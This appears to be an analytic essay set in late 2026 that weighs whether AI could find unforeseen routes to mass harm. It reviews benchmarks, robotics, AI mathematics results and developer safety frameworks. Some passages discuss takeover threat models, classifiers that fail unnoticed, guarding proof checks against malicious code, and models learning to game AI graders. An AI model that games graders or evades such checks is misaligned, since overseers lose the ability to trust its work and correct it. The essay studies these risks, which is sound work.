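Scores on different AI tests can correlate because newer models do better on all of them, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a test that covers models from a long period will correlate with nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The adjustment may also remove too much, because later models really are better.

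Size has a similar effect. Larger models tend to do better at everything, and when Kearns adjusted for size in an older set of models, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Companies also train their models on much the same text, borrow one another's methods and try to do well on the same tests. A larger or cleaner collection of text can raise scores in law, history and chemistry at once without creating a single ability that underlies all three. The correlation between scores in different domains is still real, but it might not extend to skills that people seldom write down.

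The choice of tests probably matters most here. Zhu left the leaderboard's only image test out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the twelve remaining tests involved handling an object or persuading a stranger. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing. Similarly, giving schoolchildren ten written exams would reveal a strong general factor but would not show who could swim.

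There is good evidence for a general factor in work that a model can do by reading and writing. Researchers would need to test directly whether that factor extends to other domains.

### The strongest models in late 2026

Physical action used to be the obvious gap in AI abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

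Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine, though an eight-year-old could do both chores.

Results on real robots are similar. The robotics company XDOF had Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, repeating each one 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for the previous version two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports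 that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. That share had risen from 17% to 25% over the whole previous year. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

This progress is some of the best evidence for Alexander's view, because general language models now rank above every system that engineers designed specifically for robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Kai Williams (2026) describes how people noticed that Astra had become much better at building 3D models on a computer, wondered whether it could also control a robot, and found that it could. But the same tests show the limits of a single ranking. Fable 5.2 comes first in Artificial Analysis's overall index, yet Astra easily beat it with the humanoid. In a separate robot-arm test, even OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6.2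 Sol beat Fable 78 to 75 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Mathematics is at the other extreme. Models can now solve problems that defeated every human mathematician, including the Riemann hypothesis.

In software, the results depend on what counts as success. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 had the best score in its comparison, 49.1%, which means maintainers would reject about half of its changes.

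METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would make it about ten times as long in a year.

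These horizons are approximate, partly because METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. However, errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

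Long-term planning is harder to test than coding, and the longest tests of it are coding tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model works alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best model scored 56% as of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is impressive for such long tasks, but the model always has a finished program to aim for. Most long projects have no such target, and their goals change along the way.

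In cybersecurity, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software during 2026, as Dan Williams notes. No human team is known to have worked at that pace. But finding flaws is only one part of an attack, and the count doesn't measure how well a model would do against alert defenders.

The gap between knowledge and practice is clearest in biology. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of specialist questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own expertise. The research group Active Site then ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices and reported the results in February 2026. About 5% of those who could use AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference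 that could easily be chance. Both studies used models from 2025, and the trial measured how much AI helps beginners, not what it could do with experts or a robot. Even so, AI's advantage over experts on a written test evidently did not translate into helping novices complete the laboratory tasks.

Persuasion research also lags behind the models. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Changing someone's opinion in a short debate is much easier than getting them to break the law or betray an employer, which no good public test measures.

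The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the best AI model still forecast less accurately than superforecasters, with an error score of 0.101 against their 0.081. A straight-line projection had AI catching up around November 2026, though the margin of error extended more than a year past that date. If AI catches up by then, we will soon be able to test Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting.

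Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to put a whole profile like this on one scale in *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper. They defined AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scored models out of ten on each of ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

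The zero is more informative than the overall score of 57, which doesn't show it. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics, so the scale could not have measured its successors' much greater achievements in the subject. A low score may also matter less than it seems if a model can work around the weakness, as the models in the humanoid test did when they learned from practice by keeping notes.

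### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They plausibly attribute the gap to reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. In this method, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was a good choice. Companies can have another AI grade open-ended work, but the model may then learn to get high grades without doing the work well.

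For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said neither result surprised him.

OpenAI's records of its own research also show uneven abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

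Naam (2026), an author and investor, tries to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by looking at the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees actually give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

Benchmarks clearly overstate AI's abilities, but those ratios may exaggerate by how much. Some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, even a perfect model could not reach 80% success at any task length. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the measured horizon short.

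There is a gap, but it is less clear whether it is growing, because finding out requires comparable measurements of both kinds of work at two different times. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, but it covers only one company over four months. METR's evaluation-design task gives some evidence in the other direction. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above" it. We can't tell whether that improvement is faster or slower than a tenfold increase in time horizon, because the two scales aren't comparable.

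Being able to check answers is also only part of the explanation. Anyone can see whether the laundry is in the washing machine, yet every model failed to put it there. Progress seems to depend on whether a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn the result of each one quickly and easily. Proofs and programs allow this. Household chores do too, once someone builds a good enough simulator, which may be one reason robotics is catching up so fast. Negotiations with a suspicious official and experiments that take a month don't allow it.

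### Would automating AI research lift every domain?

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, its weak domains might not stay weak for long. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

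According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

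METR warns that all this is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that extra computing power did not explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

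These figures all cover well-specified tasks. If a company doubled its pace on such tasks, the index would look the same whether or not its models had also become better at judging untested ideas. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up progress where feedback is clear, but almost no evidence about work where feedback is unclear.

Other domains may well benefit somewhat too. Automated researchers could find better ways to train models in general, and such improvements tend to spread, as the jump in robotics did. They could also work on the weak domains deliberately, by building simulators or collecting new data. But Amdahl's law applies here too, so faster research helps less where progress depends on physical trials that can't be sped up.

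AI research also requires judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. If models remain poor at that, automated research could make AI abilities more uneven, because the abilities that are easiest to measure would improve fastest.

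### Which weak domains would have to become strong

Premise 1 is that AI *can come to* exceed people in every domain that matters, so a weakness in November 2026 does not refute it. The history of robotics is a reason to be wary of relying on any particular weakness. A critic who cited folding and handling soft objects in August would have had to start revising the claim by November.

But the premise isn't yet true of any public model. In late 2026, it is doubtful that these models can work reliably on long, messy projects, carry out physical experiments skillfully, win people's cooperation over months, or judge which untested ideas will work. A general threat would need all of these abilities.

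If Naam's figures are even roughly right, AI agents need to become much more reliable. A 40-hour working week contains 150 periods of 16 minutes. To have an even chance of getting through all of them without an uncorrected mistake, an agent would need to succeed at each one 99.5% of the time instead of 80%. Agents can catch many of their own errors, which lowers the requirement, but they do this most easily where answers can be checked.

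Clumsy robots are only a limited safeguard, because human helpers could do the laboratory work. It would be much harder for helpers to supply judgement. In the strongest version of the threat, the AI uses a method that human experts would not recognise as workable even if they saw it, so no helper could tell the AI which of its ideas was the good one. The AI would have to find out by experiment, which takes time and attracts attention, or have better judgement than any expert. METR's staff have so far not found one AI-designed evaluation they would use, even though models know the literature on evaluating AI and experiments in that field are cheap.

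## Whether AI has already found solutions experts did not foresee

Nobody can safely test whether an AI would find an unforeseen way to cause mass harm, but people can check whether AI finds unforeseen solutions to harmless problems. Mathematics and theoretical computer science suit this test well because experts in both fields keep lists of unsolved problems, and some have publicly said how long they expected those problems to remain unsolved.

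A solution can surprise experts by arriving much sooner than they expected, by using an idea that none of them had thought of, or by leaving them unable to tell whether it works even after they have seen it. Early arrival shows only that people misjudged the pace of progress. An unexpected idea is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, but people can still review an AI's plans if they recognise a good idea when they see one. Only a solution that experts can't judge resembles strong cognitive uncontainability, the situation of the eleventh-century reader holding a design for an air conditioner.

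### Move 37

The best-known surprising idea from an AI is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone where strong players would hardly ever put one so early. One professional commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and lost the game about 170 moves later. Fan Hui, the European champion, found the move strange at first and then called it beautiful.

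Experts could not judge AlphaGo's move at first, but they soon saw what it was for, and professionals went on to study AlphaGo's style and borrow from it.

Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo, the stronger player, did not foresee. AlphaGo had also estimated the probability of this move, the 78th of the fourth game, at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played badly afterward, and Lee won.

### Solutions that came sooner than experts expected

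In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and AI specialists at 8.6%. Dan Williams contrasts these forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI up to 2026, which has held up well. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians as shocked, but adds that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success at them did not necessarily mean success in research.

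The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but unexpectedly made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The mathematician James Maynard, quoted by TechSpot, saw "no pathway" from these approaches to a proof, even on very optimistic assumptions.

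In October Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make progress on the problem, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous questions that includes this one.

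A single miss like that proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. But several expert forecasts about AI and mathematics have been wrong in the same direction, which suggests a bias. Maynard's remark may still be correct, because it was about particular approaches and the November proof may have used a different one.

These misses support premise 1 and are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a given ability is decades away. But they provide almost no evidence about whether AI has found methods that experts did not foresee. Someone who expected an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050 had already imagined AI helping to prove it, and was wrong only about the date.

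### A proof that people could check but not read

Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work produced 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a timed log of the checks. All 175,187 parts had compiled without errors by late afternoon, London time, on the day of the announcement. Less than three hours later, an independently written checker accepted the whole proof after a 28-minute run.

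The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers found every step valid. To guard against a dishonest proof, the volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two of the checkers are also mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false proof.

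Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language and first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge then admitted that this figure was a joke and that the proof was about 60,000 pages long, most of it probably unnecessary. A version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, appeared on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version by computer too.

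It is still unclear how original the proof's ideas are. In March Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the deep searches that won chess games for Deep Blue. Zador is not a mathematician and mapped the proof automatically, so this is a first impression. Kai Williams thought in late November that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to judge its ideas. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that it might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. That comparison describes the shock of the proof better than its ideas, because Go players could see within hours what was unusual about AlphaGo's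 move.

The problem may also have been solvable without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on a rival proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking the 900-page draft, but if it is correct, he solved the problem at about the same time as the AI did.

A proof that nobody can follow is only partly an example of a solution that experts can't judge. Unlike the air conditioner, a proof can't rely on facts that nobody knows, because every step has to follow from rules its readers already accept. Alpöge's proof needs only Lean's three standard axioms, and people lost patience with it because it was long, not because they lacked the knowledge to follow it. Since proofs can't rely on unknown facts, mathematics can never supply a full example of strong cognitive uncontainability, so the lack of one in mathematics isn't evidence against it in other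 fields.

The episode is less reassuring about expert review. Without Lean, mathematicians would have faced 60,000 pages with no quick way to find errors. Most plans an AI might propose, for instance in business or biology, can't be checked with any tool like Lean.

### An algorithm that nobody had asked for

The clearest example of a surprising idea comes from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the method students learn takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of effort had produced only slight improvements, so many researchers assumed that no substantially faster method existed and used that assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

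Both assumptions were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some constructions in the theory of cryptography. The model instead developed the new algorithm, writing 16 million tokens (fragments of text) with no further human input. The August result on the Riemann zeros was also a by-product of other work.

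The algorithm works on a large table of numbers produced by multiplying two long, thin ones. Suppose that the large table has *N* rows and *N* columns, that each entry takes *D* multiplications to work out separately, and that somebody wants only *N*²/√*D* of the entries. Working those out one at a time takes about

(N²/√D) × D = N²√D

steps. A known shortcut computes the entire table in roughly *N*² steps, by splitting the job into smaller and smaller multiplications that branch like a tree. The new idea is to follow only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. This would normally save very little, because each entry depends on many branches. But in one version of the shortcut, built on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, the wanted entries share most of their branches. The total falls to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, which is less than one step for each entry in the full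 table.

Researchers had already shown how to convert both 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem into this problem, in order to prove that it was hard. Because of those conversions, a fast algorithm for this problem now also gives fast algorithms for the other two.

All of the algorithm's ingredients were at least 40 years old or standard results in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, so the idea was not alien to them. Anthropic showed them the algorithm in September, and by early October they had understood it, simplified it, extended it and explained it in a way they hoped nonexperts could follow. Claude later checked the main results in Lean.

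This supports the threat argument more strongly than the Riemann proof does. Able people had searched publicly for decades, with strong incentives to succeed, and had missed a fairly short solution made from parts they already had. An expert consensus that no better method exists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least in this field. Nielsen expected many discoveries to be implicit in existing theories in this way.

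But an astonishing discovery can have very little practical effect. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent would cut the work on 3SUM by about 1%. It would halve the work only if the list contained about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Neither figure includes the algorithm's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

The third result concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total length. Since 1995 computer scientists had been able to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, but only by using an algorithm that made random choices. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that does this without random choices. As Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, they wrote that the main ideas were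 "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them, so here too people were able to judge a solution they could not find themselves.

### Is this a few lucky hits?

Companies choose which successes to announce. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

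A count based on a fixed list avoids much of this difficulty because it includes the problems that remain unsolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematics papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. Frequently mentioned problems are not necessarily important or difficult, and the count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Even so, no plausible change to the ranking would eliminate so large a jump.

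Some mathematicians had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight and are unusually easy to check. In July an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain systems of equations can be reversed, which had been open since 1939. According to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), other people had verified it by the next morning. But djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

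The assessment *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) concluded that AI had probably sped up discovery in mathematics. It reported that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of the contributions was hard to judge.

OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field.

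Sauer's example supports the claim that a generalist would find combinations that specialists miss. The trick had already been published, but few people who knew it were working on either problem. Sauer could immediately see what the AI had done, so this is another surprising idea that experts could still judge.

### From proofs to the physical world

Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that people had named this problem in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He deserves some credit for pointing to a warning sign that others could check. Kai Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

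Mistakes also slow an AI down less in mathematics. If an AI has 1,000 independent ideas, each with a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a proof checker can reject the wrong ones with almost no effort. If testing each idea took a 12-week experiment, one laboratory would need about 230 years to test them all, and a hundred laboratories would need just over two. An AI can therefore be brilliant at mathematics even if most of its ideas are wrong, but in the physical world the share of ideas that work the first time matters a great deal.

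In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules and used it to search existing compounds for new antibiotics. It identified halicin, a former candidate for treating diabetes whose structure is unlike that of standard antibiotics. Halicin later cured infections in mice. When the researchers tested the model's 99 most promising suggestions in the laboratory, 51 slowed bacterial growth, which is an excellent rate, but almost half still failed the first and easiest test.

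No chemist could have been sure that halicin would work just by looking at its formula, so in a loose sense experts could not judge the solution when they saw it. But the same is true of most drugs, so this is an ordinary feature of biology and doesn't require a superior mind. The AI's prediction also had to be tested by experiment, just as a chemist's would have been.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has got further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 people, so larger trials have to confirm the benefit. The project had begun about six years earlier, and much of that time went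 into testing the drug in cells, animals and people.

In materials science, even the checking can go wrong. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that an automated laboratory guided by AI had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and argued that none of them was new. A proof checker such as Lean could not settle the matter, because the disagreement was about how to interpret measurements.

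These cases all began before the models of 2026 existed, so they are poor evidence of the quality of those models' ideas about drugs or materials. They are better evidence of how long confirmation takes, because a patient's lungs don't respond faster to a better-designed molecule. AI models in 2026 tests also took actions their testers had not expected, but an action can be unexpected simply because nobody thought to rule it out.

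Defenders of the threat argument can now point to cases in which AI found what generations of experts had missed. Where people understand how the AI did it, it combined published ideas, and the experimental barrier doesn't prevent that kind of discovery. Defenders can't yet point to a physical invention by AI that experts thought would fail and that worked almost at once.

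## How safety tests and laws handle dangers nobody has specified

AI developers and governments have to decide now which models to release and which precautions to require, before anyone has settled whether undiscovered routes to mass harm exist. So far they have mostly prepared for dangers they can name. The leading developers each publish a safety framework, which lists the abilities the company considers most dangerous and describes what it will do when a model acquires one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, these voluntary frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

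### How a framework works

For each danger on its list, a company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make the danger serious. The company tests its models and adds safeguards if one reaches the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include protection against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

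OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development. Any catastrophe the threat argument predicts would be severe enough to qualify, but the framework covers it only if somebody can say how it would happen.

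In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. So a company may act because its tests fail to show that a model is safe, without proof that the model is dangerous. But when OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the new version did not specify how to respond to Critical capability.

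Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels in a similar way. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels prompt an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches the critical level.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025, updated April 2026) |
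|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under study | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Listed |
| Manipulating people | No threshold | Outside the framework | Listed |
| Speeding up AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Listed |
| AI acting against its operators | Threshold | Partly under study | Listed, with a tentative approach |

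"Under study" refers to what OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls research categories, which are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The companies differ most over manipulation, for which only Google DeepMind has a threshold. This difference matters because Vermeer's study for RAND concluded that an AI would need people's help to cause extinction, and manipulation is one way to get it.

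### Why a general threat does not fit the list

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. One is that people can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and another is that they can measure the abilities involved. The general superintelligence threat fails the first by definition, and probably the second too, since nobody can design a test without knowing which ability to test.

A framework brings safeguards into force if

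aᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one danger i on the list

where *aᵢ* is the model's ability and *tᵢ* is the threshold. A model could be superhuman at something that isn't on the list, or it could stay just below every threshold and still manage a plan that needed a moderate amount of several abilities. Testers could look for dangerous combinations, but they would have to think of them first.

The safeguards have the same limitation. A classifier can block questions about weapons because its designers know roughly what such questions look like. Even a classifier for a known danger can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

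Still, lists of specific dangers protect against some dangers they omit. Securing a model against theft to prevent one kind of misuse also makes it harder to steal for any other purpose. And Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. It doesn't specify the catastrophe, so in principle it includes methods nobody has imagined.

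The developers know their lists are incomplete. In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to search continuously for "unknown-unknowns". The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. About two of the report's 186 pages cover this claim. Of the eight, it matters most to anyone worried about unforeseen methods, and it is also the hardest to support, for reasons that apply to any argument that names no method.

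### The pace of AI research as a stand-in

One way to handle unspecified dangers is to watch for the ability that could produce all the other dangerous abilities. Anthropic sets a threshold for automated AI research partly because such research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly".

A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times more efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one,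 for 81-fold growth (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. According to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026), the company admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. On November 9 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced that the company as a whole had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. METR separately estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is consistent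 with the announcement.

Anthropic did not have to stop when it met the threshold, though the first version of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

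A threshold based on how fast AI is improving is a better warning of unspecified dangers than any list of specific dangers, because an unexpected ability is more likely to appear when everything is improving quickly. But the threshold could miss a dangerous ability that arrives at an ordinary pace, and the available measurements mostly cover well-specified tasks.

### What the law requires

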